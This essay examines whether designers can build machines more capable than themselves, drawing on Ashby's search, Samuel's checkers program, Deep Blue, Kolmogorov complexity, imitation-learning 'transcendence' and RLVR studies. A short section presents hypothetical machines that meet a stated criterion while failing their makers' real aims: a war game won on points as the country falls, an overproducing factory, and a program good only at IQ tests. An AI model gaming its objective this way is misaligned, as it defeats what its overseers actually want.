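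Ashby described several kinds of help. The most powerful is to solve the parts of a problem separately. Suppose a problem has a thousand parts with a hundred possible values each. There are 10²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and no conceivable machine could test them all. But if we can test each part independently, 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 tests are enough, which take little more than a day at one test a second. The monkey who types *Hamlet* with each correct letter locked in place is also solving the parts separately.

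A search also goes faster when small changes have small effects, because the machine can then follow a series of improvements without testing everything. Ashby said this is often true in aircraft design, and that evolution would have progressed far more slowly if it were not common in nature. It is less true in chess, where moving a rook by one square can turn a winning position into a losing one. He therefore thought chess was a misleading test for a mechanical brain.

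Prior knowledge helps too. Someone who notices that 8,051 is 49 less than 8,100 can write it as 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. This takes one attempt instead of 23 divisions, although the trick is only this fast when the two factors are close together. Designers who understand a problem well can leave less of the work to search, but they can also make up for some of what they don't know with a faster machine or a longer search.

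### The program that beat Samuel

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program in the 1950s that learned to play checkers. In 1959 he reported that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours of play to beat the person who wrote its program. Wiener used IBM's checkers program as his main evidence that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

Wiener explained that the simplest program of this kind gives fixed weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program, he said, also stops from time to time to review its past games, works out which weights would have fitted best with the games it won, and then plays with those. Suppose one move wins a piece but loses three points of mobility, while another wins no piece but gains two points. If a piece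 is worth 10, the first move scores 10 − 3 = 7 and the second scores 2, so the program takes the piece. If its record of wins and losses leads it to lower the value of a piece to 4, the first move scores only 1 and the program plays the second.

Samuel chose the list of features and the rule for changing the weights, but the program used that rule to set the final weights. He could not have chosen equally good ones unaided, or he would have used them in his own play. This is close to what Ashby had asked for in 1952, because the program's judgement of positions improved, not only its speed. Wiener said that people who had played against these programs found them original in their tactics and even in the weights behind their strategy. He also reported that they were clumsy in the endgame, when few pieces are left and position matters more than attack, because they used the same strategy at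 every stage.

Samuel rejected Wiener's conclusion in a reply published later in 1960. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. The intentions it seems to have are those of its programmer, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down.

Samuel and Wiener agreed about what the program had done. Samuel was thinking of the rules, which all came from him, while Wiener was thinking of the weights and moves, which did not. But Samuel's description doesn't support the creator principle. If he had put in everything that came out of the program, then he had put in better checkers than he could play, so a designer's own skill doesn't limit the machine's.

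Samuel's argument that the machine has no will was stronger, and Wiener did not need to deny it. Wiener allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but his practical concern was that this may happen long after the machine has finished its task. The programs of 1960 improved their policy within one game. Wiener expected the brain to remain better at some higher level of thinking for a long time, although he saw no particular limit that machines could not eventually pass.

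### Deep Blue and its programmers

Deep Blue, a chess program built by IBM, defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In his November 2008 essay *Building Something Smarter*, Yudkowsky used it to explain how people can make something that is better than they are. According to a later summary of the essay, this is possible, has happened and is "not paradoxical".

He imagined programmers who record a good move for every position. Even if they had time, he argued, the program would play no better than they do, because every move in it would be one of theirs. To get better chess, they would have to program a search for winning moves. Deep Blue's programmers knew the rules of the game and what counts as winning, but they played nowhere near as well as Kasparov, let alone Deep Blue. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster whom IBM employed as an adviser, was also weaker than Kasparov.

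Yudkowsky's claim about recorded moves needs a small correction. If the programmers spent a week choosing the move for each position, the program would play those moves in a second and never get tired, so it would beat them in an ordinary game. It would still be unable to play a move that they couldn't find in a week, but a program that searches for moves could do that too.

In return, the programmers lose the ability to predict the program's moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that if you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could make the same moves and play at least as well. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict its moves without a machine's help. They can still predict the result. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a passenger whose friend drives her to the airport through an unfamiliar city. She can't tell which way the friend will turn at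 the next corner, but she can be fairly sure that they will arrive.

Deep Blue's programmers could in principle predict its every move, as a follower of Lovelace might reply, by working through the program with pencil and paper. They could factor 8,051 by hand in the same sense, but the chess calculation is far longer. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person who examined one position a minute without sleeping would need about 68,000 years to choose the same move, so the programmers don't know how to find it in any ordinary sense.

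Many people felt that Deep Blue had won the wrong way. In a 1999 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky dismissed its victory as "simply brute force" and wrote that it could not be compared to cognition. This doesn't contradict his later essay, which relies only on the fact that the programmers had built a better player than themselves. But Ashby had excluded brute calculation in 1952, so a defender of the principle could say that Deep Blue out-calculated its designers without having better judgement. This is a fair description of much of its advantage. It fits later programs less well, because they play much better chess with much less computing power, as Yudkowsky and Rogstad note in *Deep Blue*. A program that examines fewer positions and still plays better must be selecting or evaluating them better. Some of that improvement came from programmers with better ideas, and some from programs that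 learned from games, as Samuel's had.

### When success is hard to state

In all these examples, the designer can write down a criterion that a machine can check quickly. A number divides 8,051 or it doesn't, and a chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Someone could accept everything above and still object that most of what we value in an intelligent person can't be checked this way. A machine has no rule for determining whether it has written a good poem or given wise advice.

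*Is There a Science of Breakthrough Thinking?* concedes that real problems rarely have criteria as neat as those of chess, which people designed to be free of vagueness. It still argues that we can describe the creation of poems, paintings, scientific theories and even recipes for bouillabaisse in the same terms, as a search through possible states with some way of judging progress and success. This is a plausible description of thinking, because a poet also tries out lines and crosses most of them out. But a programmer would need to write down the poet's way of judging, and she can't, because it is in the poet's head.

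The designer could have a machine generate poems and a human critic keep the best. A critic who reads one poem a minute for eight hours gets through 480, so a day's work supplies about 9 bits of selection, compared with 30 for a machine that can test a billion candidates by itself. The critic also can't select for a quality she doesn't recognise. But people often recognise things they could not have produced. Many readers who can't write a good poem can tell a good one from a bad one, and anyone who knows the rules of chess can see that a king is in checkmate without knowing how to bring it about.

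Other criteria are easy to state but slow to check. Ashby wanted his amplifier to solve social and economic problems, and proposed that it look for a form of organisation with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. A computer could quickly compare these numbers with official statistics, but somebody would first have to run the society for years, and nobody can do this for a billion candidates. Ashby's remedy was to search in a model instead. He pointed out that the astronomers Le Verrier and Adams used pencil and paper to work out Neptune's position in a few months, when a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. Their model was Newton's theory of gravity, which is extremely accurate. No model of an economy is nearly as accurate, so a machine that searched in one might find a plan that works only in the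 model.

Even a criterion that is easy to check can be the wrong one. A police state that put the unemployed into labour camps and paid their families £500 could meet all three of Ashby's conditions. Wiener wrote that nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so its designers would have to use a war game. He feared that if the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt before he realises he should have stopped it six months earlier. In each case the machine may be far better than its designers at meeting the criterion and still be of no use to them.

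The objection therefore limits what designers can achieve by search, but it doesn't show that they must already know how to do what their machine does. They didn't need to for checkers and chess, and they wouldn't need to for any other task with a quick and accurate test. To search for intelligence across many tasks, they would need a test that they could apply to a machine more intelligent than themselves. They could use problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, such as factoring large numbers or forecasting next week's weather. They could also use an IQ test, since a person with the answer key can mark it without being able to solve the puzzles. But just as Wiener's machine could win the war game while losing the country, a search that kept the highest-scoring programs could produce one that was excellent at IQ tests and poor at everything else.

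## Does the mathematics of complexity forbid building a better mind?

A search takes a designer time, but her own skill does not limit what she can find. Some critics of self-improving AI believe that mathematics does limit it. They rely on a theorem about complexity, which is true and has almost the same form as the creator principle.

### The shortest program

The theorem is about Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. The instruction "print 01 500,000 times" produces a million binary digits. It has 22 characters, or 176 bits at eight bits per character, so the million-bit list has a complexity of at most about 176 bits. If the digits come from a million coin tosses, the program almost always has to contain more or less the whole list, because there are far fewer short programs than lists. There are 2ⁿ lists of n binary digits,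 but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are more than 10 bits shorter than such a list, so fewer than one list in 1,024 can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

The exact number depends on the programming language, but for any two languages the difference never exceeds a fixed amount, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other.

Complexity in this sense differs from what people usually mean by the word. According to *Complexity and Intelligence*, a whole universe can be simpler than one planet in it. A program that prints everything that ever happens needs only the laws of physics, which Yudkowsky guesses would take 500 bits. A program that prints only the Earth must also specify where to find it. The coin tosses, which nobody would call intricate, have about the highest complexity possible for a list of their length.

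### A creator principle that is true

Suppose that a program p takes no input and prints another program, q. Then

K(q) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c is a fixed number of bits, the same for every p and q. To prove this, take the shortest program that does what p does, and put in front of it the instruction "run the following program, then run whatever it prints". The combination behaves exactly as q does. Its length is K(p) plus the length of the instruction, which is c, and the shortest program for q can't be longer than that.

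A long chain of programs hardly helps. If p prints a program that prints another, and so on for a million generations, we can produce the last one with a loop that counts to a million. Writing that number takes about 30 bits, so the last program can be only slightly more complex than the first. Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ competing organisms and prints the winner. However intricate the winner looks, its complexity can exceed that of the simulation's rules by no more than the constant.

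Replacing K with I in the inequality gives the creator principle with a small allowance. So the question is whether a more intelligent program must have a higher K.

### Does better prediction need more complexity?

In 2023, a Twitter user called Anton argued that a creator must be at least as intelligent as what it creates. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes most of his argument, which is roughly as follows.

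1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world correctly from the available information.
2. A program that predicts more of the world must express more of the world's complexity, so it is more complex itself.
3. To improve itself, a program p₁ must therefore write a program p₂ with K(p₂) > K(p₁).
4. No program can write a program more complex than itself.
5. So no program can improve itself.

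Step 4 is the theorem without its constant, and the mistake is in step 2. A commenter on the post compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first stores a hundred measured points and connects them with straight lines. The second stores the ball's starting position and velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity, and calculates a parabola. If each point consists of a time and two coordinates, the first program stores 300 numbers and the second stores five. Yet the second is more accurate between the points, and it can also predict where the ball will go after the last one.

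According to the reply to Anton, errors contain information too. A bad predictor makes its own particular errors, and any program that reproduces its behaviour has to reproduce them. Yudkowsky similarly says that swallowing a bucket of random bits would raise your complexity without making you better at mathematics. A program can therefore improve by discarding information, and the theorem does not rule that out.

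Some commenters read Anton more charitably and suggest he may have meant that p₁ is already the shortest program that predicts as well as it does. Any better predictor would also predict at least that well, so it couldn't be shorter than p₁. This is correct, but a better predictor could be the same length as p₁, and the theorem allows up to c bits more, so p₁ could still write one. The argument also applies only if p₁ is the shortest possible program of its ability, which the first AI people write is very unlikely to be.

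### A perfect chess player in a few pages

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run. Consider a chess program that works out the value of a position like this:

1. If the game is over, the value is 1 if the player to move has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if that player has lost.
2. Otherwise, try every legal move and use the same method to work out what the resulting position is worth to the opponent.
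3. Reverse the sign of each result, because the opponent's gain is the player's loss, and take the highest.

The program then plays a move with the highest value. If its rules include those that end long games in a draw, every game ends, so the calculation does too. The program plays perfectly because it never makes a move that turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. The rules of chess and these three steps fit on a few pages of code, which a programmer who plays chess badly could write.

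Searching every possible game would take far too long. If a player has about 30 legal moves each turn and a game lasts 80 turns in total, there are 30⁸⁰, or about 10¹¹⁸, games of that length. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need 10¹⁰⁰ seconds, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. A program that recognised repeated positions would need far less time, but still far too much. Suppose somebody wrote a second program that always chose the same moves as the first, each within a minute. It would be the best player in history, but if we measure complexity by what a program does, the two would have the same K. So the theorem doesn't rule out a program writing a much faster version of itself.

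*Computation complexity of AGI design* uses a measure of complexity that counts time by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. It conjectures that programs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle a wide range of mental tasks, score so high that finding one from scratch is practically impossible. But even an enormous running time has a small logarithm. A calculation of 10¹¹⁸ steps adds only log₂ 10¹¹⁸ ≈ 392 bits, the equivalent of 49 characters of code, so the perfect chess program is simple by this measure too.

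Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't support the creator principle. The post suggests that evolution found the hard part of human intelligence by extraordinary luck, and that people could still build something more intelligent than themselves by copying that part from the brain and improving the rest.

### Programs that take in data

The theorem applies to programs without input, but any useful AI takes in data. An interpreter, which runs whatever program it receives, has a fixed and fairly low complexity, yet with the right data it can do anything that any other program can.

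The same is true of training. A language model's settings can take up far more space than the code that trained it, and much of their content comes from the training text. The finished model can't be much more complex than the code, the training text and any random choices combined, but the engineers wrote only the code.

There is also no obvious shortage of complexity. *Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009) cites a compression of the human genome to 1.66 bits per letter. At that rate, the genome's three billion letters take up about five billion bits, or 620 megabytes, much less than an ordinary phone can store. This covers only the inherited part of what produces an adult mind, which also needs a body and an upbringing, but people can give a machine thousands of times as much data.

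Yudkowsky warns against overestimating the importance of input. Looking at the stars tells you where you are, but he doubts that it can teach you any mathematics you couldn't have worked out with your eyes closed. He thinks closed programs are much less limited than they sound. He imagines someone writing a 400-bit program that, with unlimited computing power, would generate a universe containing a vast civilisation of superhuman minds. The programmer would be more complex than the whole civilisation, because it takes far more than 400 bits to specify one particular human brain, but the civilisation would still be far better at mathematics. This is a thought experiment, and nobody knows whether 400 bits would be enough. But the theorem doesn't rule out such a program, so it can't prove the creator principle.

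### Legg's theorem

General prediction does require complexity when a computer has to carry it out. According to the reply to Anton, an ideal reasoner needs only a short program because it can use Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones when predicting. This method has a short description, but no computer can carry it out exactly. Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no method a computer can carry out is both as simple and as general as Solomonoff induction.

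Legg considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor uses the first digits of a sequence to predict the next one. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and it may use unlimited time, memory and data. Legg proved that any predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity n or less must itself have a complexity of at least n, minus a constant.

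The proof uses the fact that, for any predictor, we can write a program that works out each of its guesses and prints the opposite digit. Suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and from then on guesses that the last digit will repeat. The program prints 1, the predictor then guesses 1, the program prints 0, and so on. The result is 101010…, a very simple sequence, and the predictor gets every digit wrong. In general, the contradicting program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a predictor of complexity k always fails on some sequence whose complexity is about k or less. If it can learn every sequence up to complexity n, then n can't be much greater than k.

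Together with the earlier theorem, this implies that a program of complexity k that takes no input can't print a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity much higher than k.

But the ceiling is the most that anything of complexity k could achieve, and most things of that complexity achieve far less. Yudkowsky explains this with a related theorem about the halting problem, which is to tell whether a program will ever stop. In principle, a machine with 500 internal states might solve it for all machines of up to about 500 states, but he writes that he would "drop dead of shock" if one solved it for all machines of up to 50. So a creator far below its own ceiling can build something much closer to that ceiling.

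The ceiling also applies only to learning *every* sequence up to a given complexity. A predictor that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence of a billion random digits followed by endless zeros, though the sequence is far more complex than the predictor.

Legg also showed that the difficult sequences are practically impossible to compute. A single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program, from some point on, always reaches the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. For the hundredth digit, that limit is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a machine running a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years, and the limit doubles with each further digit. Complex predictors are necessary only for sequences that exceed this limit again and again, whichever program generates them. The short predictor is as impractical as the perfect chess program, because it runs all short programs.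 Still, it shows that the obstacle to predicting any sequence we could realistically meet is computing time rather than the complexity of the predictor.

Legg's last result is that, when n is large enough, a given system of axioms can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, even when it does. He puts the threshold at around 1,000 and concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This would trouble designers who want a guarantee before they build a machine, but they could still build one and test how well it predicts.

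Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, also concludes that there is no universal learning method. Sterkenburg traces the problem to a conflict the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already pointed out between two demands of computability. If a computer could imitate the human mind, people have no universal method either, and a machine can surpass them without one.

### Machines of a higher class

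Selmer Bringsjord, a professor and AI laboratory director at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, makes a stronger claim based on the theory of computation. In Mind Matters News' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), he says an intelligence explosion is mathematically impossible because "a machine at one level cannot create a machine at another level".

By levels he means classes of computing machine. A machine with a fixed number of states, such as a turnstile, can't check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long formulas, because it would have to count without limit. A Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can do this, but it can't solve the halting problem. It also can't write a program that solves it, because a single Turing machine could then write the program and run it, and so solve the problem itself.

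Bringsjord's claim is false as a general rule. A machine with a fixed number of states can print any fixed text, including a program that needs a Turing machine to run it. The claim holds for Turing machines and the halting problem, but only if everything the machine writes must also run on a Turing machine. The philosopher David Chalmers makes a similar point in *The Singularity*, a reply to Bringsjord and other critics. He notes that if no computer can imitate some physical processes, an AI that can manipulate the world might build a machine out of those processes.

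His main objection is that intelligence doesn't depend on computational class. If human minds do no more than a Turing machine can, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think Einstein is near the top of it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of an ant, which might come to understand human civilisation if it had billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks. No ant has that much time or storage, so in practice ants and people differ enormously.

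Bringsjord also argues that people belong to a higher class than Turing machines, so ordinary AI could never catch up with them. Chalmers sees little reason to believe this. He replies that if it were true, natural processes in the brain would presumably be responsible, and engineers might be able to use the same processes in a machine.

Bringsjord says that if class can't increase, machines can only get faster, and speed isn't intelligence. Nobody admires Aristotle for working quickly, or thinks less of Proust for spending a long time on a sentence. This is reasonable when the difference is between a week and a month, but not when one program needs a minute for a chess move and another needs longer than the age of the universe, because only the first can play chess.

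In the same interview, Bringsjord said that no machine could instantly turn one sentence into a coherent 500-word story, except perhaps by plagiarism. Language models now do this in seconds on ordinary computers, so the task evidently didn't need a higher class of machine.

### Conservation of information

Marks, who sides with the creator principle, and William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, argue that a search can't create information. In one example, a lock has five wheels with ten digits each, which makes 100,000 combinations. A person allowed eight tries has a chance of 8 in 100,000, which they express as a difficulty of 13.6 bits. Learning that all the digits are even leaves only 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. The chance rises to 8 in 3,125, and the difficulty falls by 5 bits to 8.6. Dembski and Marks call this gain "active information" and attribute it to the programmer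 who builds knowledge of the problem into the search.

But the programmer isn't the only possible source. Dembski and Marks themselves mention that a safe-breaker can listen to the tumblers. If each wheel clicks at the right digit, a machine that listens needs to try at most ten positions per wheel, or 50 in all. Its programmer has to know that the wheels click, but the machine gets the five digits from the lock. Dembski and Marks's measure, like Ashby's bits of selection, also rises when a machine simply makes more attempts.

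Their argument draws on several results. The best known is the no-free-lunch theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready, who proved that no search method beats blind guessing on average over all possible problems. For example, with three candidates, each either good or bad, there are eight possible problems. Whichever two candidates a searcher tries, at least one is good in six of the eight problems, and the result of the first try never helps her choose the second.

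Dembski has used the theorem against Darwin's theory of evolution. The human genome has about three billion letters, so there are roughly 10 to the power of 1.8 billion possible sequences of that length, and blind guessing would never find one that produces a complex animal. If no other method is better, he argues, an intelligent designer must have built the necessary knowledge into evolution.

Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, accepts the mathematics but considers it banal and irrelevant to biology. The theorem averages over every possible problem with equal weight, which is the same as throwing dice separately to decide how good each candidate is. In such a world, changing one letter of an animal's DNA would be as drastic as replacing all of them. Real problems are nearly always more orderly. Häggström points out that we usually have at least a rough idea of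 how quality varies among the candidates, and that a method using this can do much better than guessing.

Dembski (2006), in *The Conservation of Information*, replies in effect that somebody first has to find the good method, which requires a "search for a search". This would be a serious difficulty if we had to draw our methods at random from all conceivable ones. But engineers live in an orderly world and have already learned a lot about it. One can still ask where the order came from, though if the answer is God, we again learn nothing about how clever the engineers are. A machine also only has to do well in this world, not in every conceivable one, to be more intelligent than people.

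### When each improvement is harder than the last

The writer Ramez Naam doubts that machines could improve themselves explosively, because he expects the difficulty of designing a mind to grow faster than its intelligence. In an example quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, he supposes the difficulty grows as the square of the intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

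The figure can be reproduced with a team of intelligence 1 and an AI of intelligence 2. Designing a mind of level N takes N² units of work, and a mind of level N does N units of work a year. In one year the AI does 2 units of work, so it can design a mind of level √2 ≈ 1.4. That is 70 percent of the AI's level but still 40 percent above the team's. The example starts with a machine twice as intelligent as its makers, so it assumes that the creator principle is false and bears instead on whether improvement will run away.

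By the same rule, the team would have needed four years to design the AI. If the AI also gets four years, it does 8 units of work and can design a mind of level √8 ≈ 2.8. Naam's follow-up post starts from something like this, since it assumes that a mind of level 1 can create one of level 2. If every generation gets four years, the levels are

1 → 2 → 2.83 → 3.36 → 3.67 → 3.83 → …

They approach 4 but never pass it. Naam is therefore right that there would be no explosion under these assumptions, but each machine would still be more intelligent than the one that designed it.

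The assumptions may also be too pessimistic. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that Naam holds the available computing power fixed, although an intelligent machine might obtain more of it. It adds that proofs of difficulty usually concern perfect answers in the worst case. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, the number of possible routes grows so fast that 20 cities allow about 60 million billion. Yet programmers have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. If designing minds is similar, designing a better mind, rather than the best possible one, may take much less work than the worst case suggests.

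## How can a system outperform the people it learned from?

Neither search nor the mathematics of complexity prevents a designer from building a machine that outperforms her. But a language model starts by learning to predict text that people wrote, which amounts to imitating them. An apprentice who copies everything his master does, including the mistakes, will become only as good as his master.

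*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this intuition. Suppose each question is equally likely to go to any of several teachers. A perfect imitator gives every answer as often as the teachers together give it, so its average score is the average of theirs. If three teachers score 60, 70 and 80 percent, the imitator scores 70. An average can't be higher than the highest number that goes into it, so an imitator of this kind never beats the best teacher, and the creator principle is true for it.

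The proof assumes that the imitator repeats its teachers' mistakes as often as they make them, that every teacher is equally likely to speak on every subject, and that the imitator learns only from these teachers. Real systems can violate each of these assumptions.

### Averaging out errors

Suppose that three judges answer yes-or-no questions, that each is right 70 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

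0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

If three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78 percent of the time. With eleven such judges the majority is right 92 percent of the time, and with 101 it is right over 99.99 percent of the time, although each judge is still right only 70 percent of the time.

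Majority voting lowers accuracy if the judges are usually wrong. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of three judges is right 35 percent of the time, and the majority of eleven is right 25 percent.

It also stops helping where the judges share their errors. Suppose a common misconception makes all of them wrong on 20 percent of the questions, and on the rest each is right 87.5 percent of the time, independently of the others. Each judge is still right 70 percent of the time overall, because 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. But the majority vote of eleven judges is now right only 80 percent of the time instead of 92, and a million judges would do no better, because they would all still be wrong on a fifth of the questions.

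When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. If 40 out of 100 people choose the right answer and the other 60 split evenly among ten wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only six votes.

A language model can produce the same effect as this kind of vote without counting anything. It gives every possible continuation a probability. If it had learned from those 100 people, it would ideally give the right answer 40 percent and each wrong answer 6 percent. A program that draws an answer at random with these probabilities is right 40 percent of the time, like the people, while one that always takes the most probable answer is right every time.

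Developers choose between these extremes with a number called the sampling temperature, τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of the right answer in the example rises from 40 to 82 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the temperature approaches zero.

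### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They took about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023 and trained separate models on games by players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

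At a temperature of 0.001, the models that learned from players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 is expected to score about 95 percent of the points against a player rated 1000. The models outperformed the players they learned from only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 improved the model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then make one terrible move. If different players make different mistakes, the most common move in a critical position is often a good one.

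The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a stronger player in the same way. They also found that moves in common positions varied less in the 1500 games than in the other two sets, which fits this explanation. This is weak evidence, because they compared only three sets of games, and the players' strength also differed between them.

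The result shows that a model can remove errors, but the researchers write that it offers no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. Still, the model played better than everyone whose games it had learned from, contrary to the intuition that an imitator can't surpass those it imitates.

### Combining what different people know

A majority vote can't remove a misconception that most people share. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways besides removing errors that a model can surpass its sources. The model can select the right source for each question, or it can combine facts from several sources to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

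They tested all three using a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that the model could not already know the answers. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about others, then trained GPT-2, an older language model, on short texts the experts produced. When 100 experts were each right about only 20 percent of the facts, with independent errors, the model answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly at low temperature.

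Selection works even when errors are shared, as long as people write more about what they know. Suppose 90 laypeople have the same false belief about a law and ten lawyers know better. If each layperson mentions it once and each lawyer mentions it 20 times, the training text contains 90 wrong statements and 200 right ones. The most probable answer is the right one, although nine out of ten people are wrong. In the experiment, a model trained on text from experts who each knew just 1 or 10 percent of the facts could be almost perfect. This took many experts with different specialities, and accuracy fell when they wrote more about things they didn't know.

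This is how a chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well, an example from Abreu and colleagues. Such breadth is part of what many intelligence tests measure, since they include questions on vocabulary and general knowledge as well as reasoning. If intelligence means reasoning alone, a critic could fairly object that this is only breadth, and that an encyclopaedia also contains more than any of its contributors knew.

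A system can go further by combining facts that different experts know. One expert might know which company a woman works for, and another might know where that company has its headquarters, but neither could name the city where her employer is based. Abreu and colleagues trained a somewhat larger model on the separate facts and on 80,000 combined facts that individual experts did know. It then correctly answered 34 percent of the questions that needed two experts, while simple shortcuts would have got 20 percent. Rewording the training texts raised this to 37 percent. When the model could write down the intermediate step, in this case the name of the company, it got more than 60 percent.

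Writing down the step makes the task easier because some expert knows each half of the answer, so the model only has to select twice. When the step was not written down, the model combined facts rather poorly. The classification also leaves out the discovery of skills that no teacher had, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge. To discover such skills, a system must learn from something besides its teachers.

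### Learning from results

A player can also learn by finding out which moves win, as Samuel's checkers program did. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess entirely this way. It consists of a network that suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search that uses these suggestions to look ahead. AlphaZero started with only the rules and played against itself. After each batch of games, training shifted the network's suggestions towards the moves that the search had preferred, and its estimates towards the actual results. The improved network then made the next search more effective.

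AlphaZero became much stronger than any human player without training on any human games. The proof about imitators doesn't apply to it, because it had no teachers whose scores could be averaged.

Developers now train language models on results too, using a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made it famous. It usually starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and works as follows.

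1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, often eight.
2. A program checks each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests.
3. Training makes the correct attempts more probable and the incorrect ones less probable.
4. The cycle repeats with other problems.

Like Ashby's chess player, the model could in principle find methods that none of its developers knows. Whether it does so has been in dispute since 2025.

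### New ability or better aim?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this training adds no new ability. They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

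1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds only 1 percent of the time therefore has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. This means that training can improve a model's usual performance and still reduce the number of problems it can ever solve. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average with one attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
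|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that the trained model's abilities come from the base model and can't exceed it.

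Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the conclusion. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts would almost certainly solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can't increase the number of problems the model can solve. Yet most of the training goes to such problems, and it makes the model's answers less varied. In their experiment, late training raised the success rate with one attempt only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while the rate within 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. They argue that a falling total can hide real gains. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, although the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, it outperformed the base model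 on difficult tests even with 256 attempts.

A model can fail a problem 256 times and still be able to solve it. With a 0.1 percent chance of success per attempt, it would fail all 256 attempts 77 percent of the time, so some of the newly solvable problems may have been solvable all along. Chance is less likely to explain the result of the experiment with the selected problems, because that experiment compares overall success and not just the problems that went from unsolved to solved.

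Training doesn't always shrink the range of problems a model can solve, either. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a small model through 13 stages of training on grade-school arithmetic. Its success rate rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent with one attempt and from 94.5 to 96.9 percent within 256 attempts. They still side with Yue, because the model could already solve nearly everything at the start. They also planted arithmetic errors in its reasoning and tested how well they could detect the errors from its internal activity. This hardly changed during training, so the model apparently didn't get better at representing such errors internally. But the experiment used a model with only one billion settings and one easy task, which left little opportunity for a new ability to appear.

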